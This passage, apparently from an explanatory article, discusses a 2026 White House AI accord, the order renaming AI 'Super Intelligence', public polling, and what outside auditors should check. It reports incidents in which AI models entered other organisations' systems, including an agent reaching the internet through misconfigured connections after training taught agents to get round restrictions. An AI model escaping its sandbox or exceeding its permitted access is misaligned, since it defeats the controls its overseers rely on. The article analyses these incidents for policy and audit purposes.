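By autumn the argument in Washington was largely about speed. Ortutay and Sanders reported that even leaders of AI companies wanted a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while Trump resisted one for fear of losing ground to China. Employees titled their own letter "Pacing the Frontier." People who say AI development is "too fast" can mean that the models are becoming too capable for anyone to control, or that companies are cutting corners on tests they could run properly with more time.

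The accord that Trump and the companies signed on 29 September is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Four of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had confirmed during the summer that their models had entered other organisations' systems. The other two are Nvidia and SpaceX. The overlap makes the incidents relevant to the accord but doesn't prove they caused it, because any agreement with the leading American developers would have included those four. The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas are much more clearly linked to the incidents, since officials asked for records of security incidents.

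AP-NORC finished interviewing the day before the accord, so its finding that 31 percent approved of Trump's handling of AI does not reflect public reaction to the accord.

### Calling all AI "Super Intelligence"

The agreement's full name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On the day he signed it, Trump also ordered federal agencies to call AI in general "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged.

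Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds people at almost every kind of thinking. Under the order, "Super Intelligence" covers a program that sorts an agency's mail as well as one that can break into a protected network. The term implies a level of capability, but no one has to test for it, and outsiders have no comparable definition to check it against. When OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability "Critical", it had a written definition, which the UK AI Security Institute later compared with results.

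"Super Intelligence" implies ability, while "rogue" implies intent, but the two terms could reinforce each other. "Super Intelligence breaches agency records" suggests that nobody could have prevented the breach, even if the cause was a simple program with the wrong permissions. The term also conflicts with Associated Press Stylebook guidance, issued six days earlier, that AI systems do not think or understand. Journalists who follow the Stylebook will now have to translate official documents before quoting them.

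None of this shows that the new name will change what people believe. In experiments, labels such as "trustworthy" had little effect on blame, and many people may treat "Super Intelligence" as a slogan. The accord's name could instead mislead people by suggesting that it concerns machines that don't exist yet, although its first deadlines apply to companies' conduct now.

Pollsters have a practical reason to avoid the term "Super Intelligence". If a pollster switched to it in 2027 and found more fear, nobody could say how much of the increase came from the name. Pew has changed its wording before. Its first question about concern and excitement, in 2021, referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and included a short definition, whereas later versions said "artificial intelligence (AI)". Pew treats the results as one series, which is probably reasonable for so small a change.

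### What an auditor should check

People who see the Hugging Face intrusion as a machine breaking free tend to want limits on what companies build. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted companies to slow down. People who blame the intrusion on a careless company tend to want incident reports and liability. A pause would do little about careless testing of existing models, and liability would do little to reassure people who expect irreversible damage, because it works mostly after the damage is done.

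In a Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent of Americans said they would require AI companies to meet independent standards, even if that slowed development. Low trust in government and companies may help explain this support. In Pew's February survey, 67 percent had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten lacked confidence that companies would develop it responsibly.

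This agreement may not extend to the details, because an auditor would check different things under each frame. If the main danger is the model, the auditor should test how often it ignores limits and whether training has rewarded it for doing so, whereas if the main danger is the company, the auditor should examine internet connections, monitoring and how staff respond to alarms. The Hugging Face intrusion required both kinds of audit, because an audit of the model alone could have missed the on-call staff who let the test continue on 27 June, and an audit of the sandbox alone could have missed the training exercises that taught agents to get round restrictions.

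The accord requires companies to hire their auditors by 31 December, a month before the minimum standards for internal controls are due, so they may sign the first contracts before anyone knows what the auditors have to check. The term "internal controls" seems closer to the view that the companies were careless. But the six companies do not include Irregular, the contractor involved in incidents at four of them, and an auditor who checks only the developer's own systems would miss the misconfigured connections that gave Claude internet access. The companies will also choose and presumably pay their auditors, which gives the auditors some of the same reasons for tact that METR acknowledged in August.
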